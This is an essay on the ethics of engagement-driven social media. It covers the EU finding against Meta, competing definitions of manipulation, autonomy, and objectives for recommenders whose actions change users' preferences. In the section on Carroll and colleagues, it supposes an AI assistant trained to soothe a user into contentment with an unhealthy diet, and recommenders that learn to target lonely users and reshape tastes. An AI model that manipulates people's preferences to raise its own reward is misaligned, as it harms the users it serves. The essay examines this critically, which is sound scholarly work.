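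On 10 July 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed on both counts (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). It said Meta hadn't properly considered how autoplay, infinite scroll and highly personalised recommendations could lead to compulsive use, and had disregarded information about how long minors spend on its apps at night. It also found that Meta's time-management tools were easy to dismiss and did little to reduce use. That is plausible, since the tool that reduced use in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues was harder to dismiss.

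| Feature | New Mexico order | Settlement with the states | Changes the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the apps | 90 hours a month for under-18s | Daily cap and night-time limits for teenagers | Effective screen-time breaks |
| Notifications | Restricted for young users | None in school hours, limits at night | No specific change listed |
| Autoplay and infinite scroll | Unchanged | Infinite scroll unchanged | Off by default |
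| Recommendations | Unchanged | Optional chronological feed for teenagers | Less focused on engagement |

The Commission's July finding against Meta was preliminary, and Meta has the right to examine the evidence and reply before any final decision. If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion based on 2025 revenue. *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May, compares the case to a preliminary finding against TikTok in February 2026. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the legal basis of the Meta finding is contestable and that the announcement was largely strategic and symbolic.

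The Commission's July finding is mainly about how the platforms hold attention. When it announced that finding, the Commission was still investigating separately whether Facebook's and Instagram's recommenders draw minors into "rabbit holes". That question bears more directly on the claim that recommenders steer people's choices.

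## The ethical argument from manipulation and lost autonomy

The lawsuits over social media are mostly about harm, but many philosophers object to something else. They argue that platforms wrong people by the way they influence them, even people who come to no harm and enjoy the time they spend. The argument has four premises:

1. Platforms direct people's attention by exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions.
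2. Influence of that kind is manipulation.
3. Manipulation undermines autonomy, which is roughly the capacity to make one's own choices for one's own reasons.
4. Anyone who undermines another person's autonomy without a good enough justification wrongs that person, even if the person enjoys the result.

Evidence can establish whether platforms exploit users' weaknesses. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined, and applying the definition requires facts about what users know and why designers chose a feature. The link between manipulation and autonomy is conceptual, but how much autonomy people lose is a factual question. The last premise is purely moral, so no experiment could settle it.

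### Exploiting weaknesses or competing for attention

Castro and Pham (2020), in *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?*, rely largely on what designers have said. They describe the four-step cycle in Nir Eyal's *Hooked*, a popular guide for app developers. First, a trigger such as a notification brings the user to the app. The user then does something easy, such as opening a message, in the hope of a reward. The reward is unpredictable. Finally, the user puts something into the product, such as a post, which makes them more likely to come back. Castro and Pham also quote Sean Parker, an early Facebook executive, who said in 2017 that the people who built these products knew they were "exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology".

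These statements are good evidence of what designers were trying to do, but weaker evidence that they succeeded, since Eyal had a method to sell. Better evidence comes from the experiment in which Allcott and colleagues attributed 31% of app use to self-control problems, though they couldn't tell how much of that was due to design.

Defenders reply that all media compete for attention. In a discussion published by American Compass, a conservative think tank, one speaker points out that writers also try to lure people into reading the next sentence. A cliffhanger exploits curiosity at least as much as autoplay does, and hardly anyone thinks novelists wrong their readers by using one.

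Castro and Pham answer a version of this objection by comparing social media with talk radio, which also sells advertising and keeps a loyal audience with one-sided commentary. A listener can switch the radio off, and the next station has no record of what they just heard, but a phone keeps sending alerts, and many people need to leave it on for work. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, add that platforms can learn each person's weaknesses and adjust to them, whereas a novelist writes the same cliffhanger for everyone. The comparison with older media is therefore fair for features that treat all users alike, such as infinite scroll, but much less fair for personalised ones.

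Defenders can also point out that people adapt. Some learn to ignore alerts, and participants in Cen and colleagues' experiment used their likes to steer a music player. But platforms adapt too, with far more data, and each new group of children starts without that experience. People may also adapt by coming to want whatever the platform offers, and that kind of adaptation would do little to defend the platform.

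### Two definitions of manipulation

Philosophers broadly agree that manipulation bypasses or exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making, but they disagree about what else it requires. Susser and colleagues define it as hidden influence. Someone who persuades you gives you reasons or incentives, and someone who coerces you leaves you only one acceptable option, but in both cases you know what is going on. A manipulator steers you without your understanding how.

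They illustrate this with a person who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of this person are tempting them but not manipulating them, because the person can see what the friends are doing and take it into account. Other friends might quietly share articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing that the person will see them and decide not to drink. These friends are manipulating the person, even though the decision is better.

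An influence can be open even if people don't know all the details. Smokers may not know the psychology behind the graphic warnings on cigarette packets, but they can tell roughly why the pictures are there. If the alcohol lobby had paid officials to introduce the warnings so that smokers would switch to drinking, the influence would have been hidden.

Klenk objects in *(Online) Manipulation* that people can see through manipulation and still fall for it. In one of Klenk's examples, an online marketing expert starts to see advertisements for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she is getting them and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her plan not to have children. Susser and colleagues would say that such a person either couldn't resist, which makes it coercion, or could have resisted and was moved by bad reasons. Neither description seems to fit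 the marketing expert, because nobody forced her and she knew that the advertisements were no reason to have a child.

Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence definition depends too much on whether the victim notices the influence. If a car buyer notices that a salesman is playing on their pride, the salesman no longer counts as manipulating them, even though he has done nothing differently. Under this definition, governments might conclude that they should educate users instead of restraining companies. Susser and colleagues have a partial answer, because they mainly judge "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A strategy can be manipulative in this sense even if some people notice it.

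On Klenk's own definition, someone acts manipulatively if they try to get a person to do, think or feel something and don't care whether their method shows that person any reasons for it. Klenk first called this "careless" influence, then replaced the word with "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan very carefully. By this definition, a feature is manipulative if its designers would have chosen it even if it hadn't shown users any reason to do what the designers wanted.

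The definitions give different results in three simple cases:

| Case | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|
| An autoplay countdown that the viewer knows about | Probably not manipulative | Manipulative if the designers wanted more viewing and didn't care whether the countdown showed viewers a reason to continue |
| A notification timed to a lonely moment | Manipulative if the company conceals why it came then | Manipulative if the company chose the time only to get a response |
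| A helpful reading list | Not manipulative unless the list has a concealed purpose | Not manipulative if the compiler chose it to show readers what is worth reading |

Uber lines up a driver's next ride before the current one ends, much as Netflix lines up the next episode. Susser and colleagues don't consider Uber's practice obviously manipulative because, although it exploits people's need for time to decide, drivers probably understand what is happening. The autoplay countdown is a little harder to classify if the company has tested several lengths and kept the one that the fewest viewers manage to interrupt. Viewers would then know about the countdown but might wrongly assume that the company set its length for their convenience.

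The lonely notification resembles a case from 2017, when a leaked Facebook strategy document reportedly described how the company could detect when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless". Facebook denied that it let advertisers target people on this basis. Susser and colleagues say that such targeting would undoubtedly be manipulative.

But a model could target lonely people without anyone at the company deciding to. It might learn that certain people respond to alerts late on a Saturday if they've had no messages all evening, and send the alerts then. Susser and colleagues require the manipulator to intend the influence to be hidden, so it is unclear whether this would count as manipulation, even though the recipient couldn't tell the difference. Klenk's definition handles this case better, since the company wanted a response and didn't care how it got one. *Types of Social Influence and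 Manipulation Without Intention* takes a similar approach by focusing on whether an influence is non-accidental. The hidden-influence definition therefore seems to have a serious gap, because so much of what a recommender does comes from training and not from anyone's decision.

Klenk's definition of manipulation has trouble with the following case. Suppose a librarian picks ten books and explains why each is worth reading, and a recommender built only to maximise clicks happens to produce the same ten books with the same explanations. By Klenk's definition, the company that runs the recommender acts manipulatively and the librarian doesn't. That may be a fair judgement of the company, but it doesn't show that its readers have lost anything.

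The choice of definition therefore affects the whole argument. Autoplay, infinite scroll and public like counts are among the features that critics attack most, but they mostly don't qualify if manipulation must be hidden. Much more qualifies if indifference is enough, because a team that keeps whatever raises time on the site hardly needs to think about users' reasons. Meta's internal graphic linking fewer notifications to less time spent is the kind of evidence needed for Klenk's test. But Klenk accepts that many ordinary sales, and some of the ways parents get young children to do things, are also manipulative in this sense, and suspects that such influence is often permissible. It would be a mistake to use Klenk's definition to show that feeds are manipulative, and then condemn them because secretly steering people undermines their autonomy.

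### What manipulation takes from people

Susser and colleagues argue that hidden influence damages autonomy in two ways. People can't deliberate competently about options if they don't know that someone has arranged those options to steer them. They may also act for reasons they wouldn't accept as their own.

One objection is that a person might have made the same choice anyway. Susser and colleagues reply that people care about making their own choices, not only about the results. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his apartment even if a decorator could do it better. Another objection is that family, friends and fashion influence everyone's choices. Susser and colleagues accept this, but point out that online manipulators use detailed information about particular people to find their weak points.

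These replies show that hidden steering can be wrong, but not that it is a serious wrong in every case. Someone who watches one clip they would otherwise have skipped has lost very little control over their life. The philosopher James Williams, who used to work at Google, gives a reason to think that small diversions add up. Williams, in *Stand out of our Light* (2018), distinguishes three kinds of light that technology can block:

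- The "spotlight" is a person's attention to what they are doing now. An alert might interrupt someone who has sat down to study Spanish.
- The "starlight" is what people steer by over time, their higher goals and values. After a year of such evenings, the person may still want to speak Spanish and be no closer to doing so.
- The "daylight" is the set of basic capacities that people need in order to have goals at all, such as the ability to reflect on what they want. Someone who loses these might no longer be able to work out whether learning Spanish matters to them.

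According to Stanford's *Manuscript Workshop with James Williams* (2018), part of the complaint is that digital technologies "privilege our impulses over our intentions". IAPP's review of Williams's book says he thinks that when you attend to something, you give up "all the things you could have attended to, but didn't". This explains how someone could enjoy every session and still lose out, since they don't see what they gave up.

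The broader claims have less evidence behind them. The experiments on notifications and time limits support the worry that apps interrupt people and, to some extent, the worry that they take time from longer-term goals, such as learning Spanish. But people who limited some apps spent part of the saved time on other apps, so the limited apps may not have been taking all of that time from such goals.

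There is very little evidence that platforms erode the capacity to set goals. The closest is Castelo and colleagues' finding that people's sustained attention improved when they blocked mobile internet. If the improvement was real, it happened within two weeks, which suggests that sustained attention, at least, recovers quickly.

### Consent, enjoyment and exploitation

Users choose to sign up, most know that advertising pays for the service, and many get a lot out of it. It may seem condescending to tell them the platform has wronged them.

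The claim that platforms wrong even contented users is much more convincing for hidden practices than for open ones. If a friend secretly reads your diary to find out what to buy you, you may love the present and still have a complaint, because the friend did it in secret. A viewer who understands the autoplay countdown and finds it convenient has no similar complaint.

Consent to use a platform is also less free than it looks. Castro and Pham note that 97% of American 12th-graders used social media sites in 2015, and that adults may need these sites to do business or hear about a wedding. The TikTok users who told Bursztyn and colleagues they would pay for everyone to quit had consented only in the sense that they preferred using it to being left out. Even people who are glad to be on a platform haven't necessarily agreed to all of its features.

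The business ethicists Vikram Bhargava and Manuel Velasquez make an argument that does not depend on anything being hidden from users. They claim that companies which addict people to social media wrong them in three ways. The companies harm users by taking time from sleep, work and friends. They also demean users, because the platform records what keeps each person engaged and uses it to keep that person there longer, so users supply the means of their own addiction. Finally, the companies exploit users, because the internet has a large and legitimate role in modern life. A gambler can stay away from casinos, but a student who can't stop scrolling may need the same phone for schoolwork and for keeping in touch with friends.

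Defenders would answer that social media also does an enormous amount of good. Bhargava and Velasquez reply that people could message their relatives and organise protests just as well without infinite scroll or unpredictable rewards, so the benefits can't justify those features. This reply is strong, though a company could say that the extra viewing pays for the free service. It would have to show that it couldn't run the service on less revenue.

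The point about data is less persuasive by itself. People also help to improve spam filters by marking messages as spam, and nobody finds this demeaning. The objection depends on whether the company uses the data against the person who supplied it, and so on whether the extra use of the platform is bad for them. The argument also assumes that users are addicted. Bhargava and Velasquez cite a survey in which 59% of American users felt addicted to social media, but measures based on symptoms usually give much lower figures. If only a small minority is addicted, the companies may still be exploiting that minority, as casinos may exploit problem gamblers, but this wouldn't show that they are exploiting everyone else.

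### Whether the market is "noxious"

Castro and Pham make a broader argument, about the market as a whole. They borrow a test from the philosopher Debra Satz, who calls a market "noxious" if it is toxic to important human values. A market in votes would be noxious even if every buyer and seller were happy with the trade. Satz looks at four things, and a bad enough result on any one of them can be sufficient. Castro and Pham think the attention economy does badly on all four:

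- It harms individuals. They rely mainly on the psychologist Jean Twenge's analysis of large surveys, in which teenagers who used social media heavily were more likely to be unhappy, lonely and depressed. They add that these problems rose sharply from about 2011, as smartphones spread.
- It harms society, by sorting people into like-minded groups and making them more extreme.
- It depends on weakened agency, since apps that follow Eyal's model are designed to get around people's judgement.
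- It takes advantage of vulnerability, since many people can't realistically opt out.

The evidence of harm to individuals can easily mislead, because many things changed around 2011 and unhappy teenagers may use their phones more. To show that social media is the cause, Castro and Pham cite three further studies, including one in which people who gave up Facebook for a week became more satisfied with their lives. Those participants knew what they had given up, so their expectations may have affected their answers. Bhargava and Velasquez cite the same three studies, so the two papers don't independently support each other. Castro and Pham acknowledge that social media may benefit older adults.

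The evidence of harm to society is weaker still. One of the main examples is a mass murderer who used 8chan, but 8chan was an anonymous message board that didn't rank posts by predicted engagement. Another is an experiment in which liberals and conservatives became more extreme after discussing politics in like-minded groups. It shows that such discussion can polarise people, but not how much like-minded discussion feeds cause. Later field experiments on feeds test this more directly, and most found small effects on polarisation or none.

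The psychologist Amy Orben has described how each new medium sets off a panic about young people. In 1941, an American paediatrician reported that more than half of the children in her study were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Few people worry about radio today. This history is a good reason to be wary of claims that rest on correlations and timing. It doesn't show that the present alarm is mistaken, because radio couldn't learn which programme would keep a particular child awake. Orben mainly criticises researchers for starting from scratch with each technology and producing answers too late to guide policy.

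Castro and Pham's points about agency and vulnerability don't depend on a mental health crisis, and they hold up better. But many useful products, including electricity and bank accounts, are hard to do without, so being unable to opt out isn't a reason to think a feature is bad, though it does make a bad feature worse.

### A duty to protect one's own attention

If autonomy matters, users may have some responsibility for protecting it too. In *Is There a Duty to Be a Digital Minimalist?* (2021), Aylsworth and Castro argue that people have a moral obligation to protect their autonomy from their phones. Their *On the Duty to Be an Attention Ecologist* (2022) takes autonomy to include at least the ability to set and pursue ends for oneself. A digital minimalist uses technology intentionally, so that it doesn't conflict with their ends. They could still use a phone often, for example if they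 have thought about it and want to spend their evenings watching videos.

Duties to oneself have been unpopular in moral philosophy since the 1950s, as Aylsworth and Castro (2024) explain in *The Duty to Promote Digital Minimalism in Ourselves*. A standard objection is that if I owe something to myself, I can release myself from the duty, so I was never bound by it. Followers of Kant reply that the duty is to respect humanity, in oneself as well as in others, and that nobody may waive it. People who don't share that view can still accept the more modest claim that it is unwise to let a phone get in the way of things one cares about.

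Aylsworth and Castro also argue for a matching duty to others, to be an "attention ecologist" who promotes digital minimalism. Kant's view that we can't be obliged to perfect others seems to rule this out, but Aylsworth and Castro (2024) reject that objection in *The Duty to Promote Digital Minimalism in Others I*. One way to answer it is to distinguish between choosing someone's goals for them and removing obstacles to goals of their own. A friend who agrees to keep phones off the dinner table is only removing an obstacle.

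A duty on users doesn't excuse companies that wrong them, just as people's responsibility to lock their doors doesn't excuse burglary. Aylsworth and Castro think that software developers also have a duty not to undermine users' autonomy. Companies could still use the users' duty as an excuse, much as Klenk fears that governments will settle for educating the public.

### When restrictions are paternalistic

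Even if platforms wrong their users, that alone doesn't justify government intervention, and it seems odd to defend people's autonomy by taking choices away from them. An article from the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, warns against putting the state in charge of people's interests. It calls restrictions on social media paternalistic and suggests that the deeper problem is that people struggle to relate to others and find their place in the world.

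This objection applies to some restrictions much more than others. A compulsory time limit for adults would override their decisions. If a platform had to turn autoplay off by default, as the European Commission wants, anyone who liked it could turn it back on. A ban on secretly timing alerts to people's moods would restrict only the company. Some people also want limits, as most participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment did. The objection is much weaker for children, whom parents and schools already restrict in many ways.

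Aylsworth and Castro (2024), in *The Duty to Promote Digital Minimalism in Others II*, draw on Kant's distinction between duties the law may enforce and duties it must leave to conscience. On this view, supporters of a law on phone use must show that it enforces something people owe one another, not only that it would make people use their phones more wisely.

Castro and Pham also want to avoid paternalism. They oppose simply limiting screen time and prefer warning labels like those on cigarettes, possibly as screens that users can't skip, together with a public campaign and restrictions on children's access. They say that tobacco regulation succeeded by treating smokers as agents. But according to the research they quote, higher taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free policies also contributed. These measures do more than inform people, so the history of smoking is weak support for relying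 on labels alone.

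## How to judge a preference that a system has helped to form

Ruth joins a video site to learn to cook. A year later she mostly watches people raging about politics, and she says she likes it. Owen, who has no interest in classical music, joins the same site. The site recommends a few famous arias, then whole performances, and a year later he loves opera. Suppose that both new tastes are real and that neither would have developed without the recommendations. Most people would probably say that the site did Owen a favour and Ruth a disservice, but it is hard to find a principle that supports both judgements.

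Ruth's new taste isn't bad just because something outside her caused it. Christman points out in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) that "no person is self-made", and Owen could equally have picked up his love of opera from an aunt. Manipulating Ruth would be wrong in itself, but a recommender might change what she wants without manipulating her, and the change could still be bad.

### The earlier self and the later self

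One option is to consider what Ruth would have thought when she joined. She would have been appalled, and the site hadn't yet influenced her, so her opinion seems to carry some weight. But Owen might have been appalled too, if he thought opera was pompous. Perhaps his earlier opinion counts for less because he had never really listened to any, whereas Ruth already knew what political shouting was like. This distinction helps with opera but not with someone who gives up a prejudice, because that person's earlier self knew what holding it was like and would have hated to lose it.

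A person's earlier preference deserves more weight when they explicitly asked the system to follow it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If she is only momentarily tempted, the assistant should probably follow her earlier request, as the limit tool did for participants in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues. If she has recovered and thought it over, refusing would be absurd.

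Asking the later self avoids this problem, and it seems respectful to take Ruth at her word when she says she likes what she watches. But the later self will always approve of a thorough enough change. In a second version of the story, Alice's assistant learns in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and is truly content. If only the later Alice's opinion matters, nothing has gone wrong. A platform that surveyed its current users might also miss people who left because they disliked what the feed was doing to them.

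### Wanting to want it

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggested looking at what people want to want. An unwilling addict wants a drug but wishes they didn't. A willing addict is glad to want it. If the desire faded, they would do whatever was necessary to get it back, according to *Frankfurt's Theory*, a university philosophy page.

Ruth's clicks on angry videos don't show whether she is glad to like them or wishes she didn't. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) uses "guilty pleasure" for a taste that someone wishes they didn't have, and "righteous pleasure" for one they are glad to have.

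But Ruth may well be a willing addict. She might be proud of her new taste and think that people who only watch cooking videos aren't paying attention. The feed may have helped cause this endorsement too. An example from Marilyn Friedman, discussed in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011), shows why this is a problem. A woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and wishes she didn't have such disobedient desires. If second-order desires always had authority, she would become more autonomous by suppressing her reluctance. Friedman thinks it is more plausible that the reluctance is the part of her to trust.

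One could require a third-order desire to approve the second-order one, but that desire would need approval too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes how Frankfurt tried to stop the regress, first by appealing to a person's "decisive commitments" and later by appealing to their satisfaction with their motives, meaning an absence of restlessness or resistance. The later answer makes the test easier for Ruth to pass, because she isn't restless.

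It is therefore good evidence of a problem if people wish they didn't like what a feed shows them, but their approval is weaker evidence that all is well. However, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, warn that a weak second-order preference shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order one. Many people have weak second-order preferences, such as a vague feeling that they ought to prefer documentaries.

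### How the preference arose

Christman's own proposal is to look at the history of a desire. Under his conditions, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they didn't resist its development while attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had attended to it. The lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

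Suppose that in March someone had shown Ruth that her angry replies to a few clips were bringing her more clips like them. If she would have tried to stop this, her taste for outrage fails the test. Owen would probably have been happy to carry on, so the test supports both of the original judgements. A platform could partly test how users would react by showing a random sample of them how their feeds had developed, then comparing how many changed course with how many other users did.

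Slow change is the hard case. By June, Ruth is already half-converted and may not mind another small change in July. If she accepts each month's change, she never resists, even though she would have resisted the whole change when she joined. Christman could reply that the feed inhibited her self-reflection, for example by never giving her a pause to think. That may be true, but it would need evidence, and someone can reflect a great deal and still change gradually in this way.

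Christman recognises that conditioning can be so severe that people still identify with a desire after learning where it came from, and that a whole life can be "coherently" manipulated. The extra conditions on reflection are meant to deal with such cases. But Christman also argues that, whatever the method of forming desires, someone could autonomously want their desires formed that way. An activist might ask for a feed that keeps them angry so that they don't lose heart, and by the history test that anger would be their own.

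A preference fails Colburn's narrower test if what truly explains it works only while hidden from the person. If a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, viewers may suddenly want some and think it is because ice cream is nice. Once they learn about the advertisements, they must either find another reason to want it or treat the desire as an unwelcome craving. Owen can learn exactly how the recommender led him to opera and still love it for the music. Ruth's taste would fail the test if it depended on, for example, mistaking familiarity for truth. Unlike Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, this test doesn't require anyone to intend to hide the influence.

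It is hard to find out what really explains a taste. Ruth will say that she learns things from the videos that the news leaves out, and she may be partly right. Familiarity probably also contributed to Owen's love of opera.

### Whether the person's life goes better

Ruth can pass all of these tests if she is contented and reflective enough. Some philosophers would therefore look at what she has come to value. *Autonomy, ethical* (Reath, 1998) describes a view on which values clearly detrimental to a person's fulfilment can indicate a lack of autonomy. It may be simpler to leave autonomy aside and ask whether her life is going better. If Ruth sleeps badly and has fallen out with her sister, while Owen has made friends at the opera house, those facts would explain the different judgements without a theory of how desires should form.

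But suppose Ruth's anger is about polluted water in her town, and she joins a campaign to clean it up. She still sleeps badly and is less happy than when she cooked, yet many people would say her life has become more worthwhile. An objective account of wellbeing has to weigh happiness against worthwhile activities like this, and people disagree about the weights. Confidence about Owen may also come partly from opera's prestige. If the site had given him a love of professional wrestling instead, and everything else had turned out the same, it isn't clear why the judgement should change.

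It also matters who applies the standard. A person can reasonably apply it to their own life, and a researcher can measure sleep and loneliness. But a platform that decided which tastes were good for its users, and steered them toward those tastes, would have a power that worries critics even more than engagement-based ranking does.

### Sour grapes where nothing is out of reach

One kind of suspect preference is what Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, calls an "adaptive preference", a preference that adjusts to what is possible. Elster uses it to challenge the idea that justice means satisfying people's wants. In the fable of the fox and the grapes, the fox can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. If he no longer wants them, a utilitarian would see no loss of welfare in keeping them from him, even though he stopped wanting them only because he thought he couldn't have them.

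Ruth doesn't fit this description, because the site has more cooking videos than she could watch in a lifetime and she knows how to search for them. One could argue that her real options are only the videos in her feed, and that the feed no longer includes cooking. That would explain why she watches fewer cooking videos. But she would be like the fox only if she had lost interest in them because she believed she couldn't get them.

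The concept of adaptive preferences fits people who feel unable to leave a platform better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes such preferences as unconscious accommodations to oppressive social conditions. "Oppressive" is too strong a word for TikTok, but a student whose friends all use it has no good way to leave, and might come to believe that life without it would be dull anyway. The students who told Bursztyn and colleagues that they would pay for everyone to quit had not adapted in this way. Students who had adapted would have asked to keep TikTok, so the survey could have understated how many are trapped.

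Colburn finds fault with the fox's preference because the fox couldn't go on thinking the grapes were sour if he knew that he thought so only because they were out of reach. A preference can have a hidden explanation of this kind just as easily where options are abundant, so Colburn's objection doesn't depend on scarcity. His account also distinguishes the fox from people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, which Elster calls "character planning". Someone who blocks short videos for a month in the hope of learning to enjoy long films, for example, knows why their tastes are changing.

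### When a score replaces a value

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a different way in which technology can change what people care about. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, tells the story of two people who went on a long European holiday with a friend and wouldn't go to the opera with her, because it involved too few steps for their Fitbits. Value capture happens in three stages:

1. Someone has values that are rich and subtle, or that they are still working out.
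2. Their surroundings present them with a simplified version, often a number.
3. The simplified version, exactly as given, comes to dominate their decisions in that part of life.

In one of Nguyen's examples, a person joins Twitter to have fun and connect with people, and ends up caring more about likes, retweets and followers. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) reports that Nguyen has restated the idea in a new book, *The Score*.

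Using a number doesn't by itself amount to value capture. Someone who counts steps for a few months, then asks whether they feel any healthier and stops if they don't, is still judging the number by their own goal. People can also be captured without changing how they describe their values. In what Nguyen calls "application capture", an academic still sincerely says that they care about truth but judges each article by how often others cite it. Organisations can be captured too, as Facebook may have been when it turned "meaningful social interactions" into a points score.

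There are two good objections to treating value capture as a harm. Everyone gets their values from outside to begin with, and people often choose to be captured, as when they buy a Fitbit hoping that the score will get them to exercise. Nguyen accepts both points, and says that an earlier version of the argument, based on autonomy, failed to answer them. The new version is based on fit. People do better when they adjust their values in response to how their lives are going, taking interest as a good sign and boredom as a bad one. Nguyen was miserable trying to climb harder and harder rock faces, and became happy after switching to elegant ones. A friend who introduces you to jazz hopes that you will come to love it in your own way, whereas users of a platform can't adjust what counts as a like.

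This is a good argument against living by a like count, but it applies less well to recommendations. Nguyen objects that a metric is the same for everyone. A feed adapts to each user in great detail, but the argument could still apply if the feed adapts to the wrong signals. Ruth's feed responds to her replies and viewing time, but doesn't detect that she feels worse afterwards. Value capture also seems a bigger risk for people who post than for people who only watch. Ruth would be a clearer case if she had started to share her recipes and then dropped the ones that got few likes.

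It is also uncertain how common value capture is on social media. Nguyen's main evidence is a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who found that a published ranking of American law schools came to dominate how applicants chose between them. Applicants have a practical reason to care about the ranking, because employers do, but Espeland and Sauder thought most applicants cared about it for its own sake. Likes can also be a means to something else, such as income or an audience for a cause. Researchers could test for capture by hiding like counts from a random group of users and seeing whether they start to post different things.

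### Why no simple objective works

Engineers face the same puzzle when they decide what a recommender should maximise. Carroll and colleagues write a person's preferences as a function $R_\theta$, where θ stands for the person's current state of mind, including their tastes, beliefs and moods. The total to maximise is then

$$U = \sum_t R_\theta(x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is what happens at step t. If what the system does can change θ, somebody has to decide which θ to put into the formula. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a serious flaw in each.

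A made-up example shows how the eight differ. Suppose a recommender will show someone ten items. Familiar items are worth 1 each and don't change the person's tastes. New items are worth −2 each by the person's original tastes. Seeing three of them changes those tastes, and every new item is worth 5 by the changed tastes. Without the recommender, the person would have kept their original tastes.

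| Whose preferences count | Ten new items | Ten familiar items | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | 29 | 10 | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
| The person's at the end | 50 | 10 | Approves any change that is thorough enough |
| The person's at the start | −20 | 10 | Holds people to tastes they might want to outgrow |
| Those they would have had without the system | −20 | 10 | Gives up on helping people to improve their tastes |
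| The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter them | Forbidden | 10 | Often allows the system to do nothing |
| The person's now, counting only the next item | −2 | 1 | Ignores costs that come later |
| One set that the designers consider correct | −20 or 50 | 10 | Somebody has to choose the set |
| All those the person could come to have, each with a veto | Forbidden | 10 | Often allows the system to do nothing |

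In the first row, for example, the person dislikes three items and enjoys seven, so the total is 3 × (−2) + 7 × 5 = 29.

The new items could be Ruth's outrage or Owen's opera. Any objective that would have protected Ruth would also have kept Owen from opera, because the numbers are the same in both cases. Carroll and colleagues note that, in their own examples, changing the story but not the mathematics can make an influence that seemed sinister look desirable. The seventh objective could treat Ruth and Owen differently, but only if the designers had already decided that opera is good for people and outrage isn't.

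The cautious objectives don't even reliably prevent bad influence. If Ruth had arrived as a fan of outrage, a system that served her initial preferences would try to keep her that way, and would pull her back if she drifted towards cooking. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial wish would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became. Counting only the next item doesn't prevent clickbait, which attracts clicks at once and disappoints people later. This is partly why YouTube explored optimizing over longer periods.

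The veto is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy π passes only if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ the person could come to have}$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total by the preferences θ, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. This does permit some influence. A language app could pass if the user is glad of the lessons both before and after learning to enjoy Spanish. But one dissenting self is enough to block a change, and the Owen who found opera pompous would dissent.

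Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows everyone's preferences and how they will change, which no real recommender does. Their examples go wrong even with that knowledge, so better data alone wouldn't solve the problem. But each example shows only that an objective can fail, not that it usually does. A music service that stuck to its users' existing tastes might be a little dull but do no real harm. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

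### Asking people how they want to change

A friend who wanted to get Owen into opera could ask him first, and Ashton and Franklin argue that recommenders need to do something similar. They criticise technical remedies that limit shifts in users' preferences, including the earlier proposal to penalise departures from "safe shifts", because some people welcome the changes a recommender causes. Causal analysis can show that the site changed both Ruth's and Owen's preferences, but not which of them would have wanted the change. To find that out, the system has to learn their meta-preferences, which are their preferences about what they prefer.

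Ashton and Franklin distinguish several kinds of preferences about preferences. People have preferences about their current tastes, as with a guilty pleasure, and about their future tastes, and these can differ. Someone with a guilty pleasure may not want to lose it, while one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. People also care how their tastes change. Someone might be happy to come to enjoy mushrooms by learning to cook them, but not through subliminal advertising.

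If a platform could predict how a recommendation would change someone, it could ask for consent beforehand. Ashton and Franklin compare this to film classification, which warns people about a film's content before they watch it. Those warnings don't predict how the film will affect the viewer, which shows how far off the idea is. A more practical suggestion is for the platform to tell users the preferences it has inferred, such as a fondness for 1970s musicals, and let them say whether they are right.

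Consent is more useful than the eight objectives for distinguishing Ruth's case from Owen's. If asked on the first day whether she would like to become someone who enjoys political rage, Ruth would almost certainly have said no. Owen might have doubted that he could enjoy opera but been willing to find out. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematics can't express a preference like this directly. They suggest that future models could let people evaluate a change from one set of preferences to another.

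Meta-preferences can change too. Ashton and Franklin think they are usually more stable than ordinary preferences, since a nearby burger bar may change what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. But they accept that a recommender could change a user's meta-preferences first and then change their other preferences with their approval. A platform could guard against this by recording users' meta-preferences when they join and checking later changes against them, though this would let users' earlier views override their later ones, even if they had been wrong about what they would come to value.

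## How the incentive to hold attention carries over to chatbots and generated media

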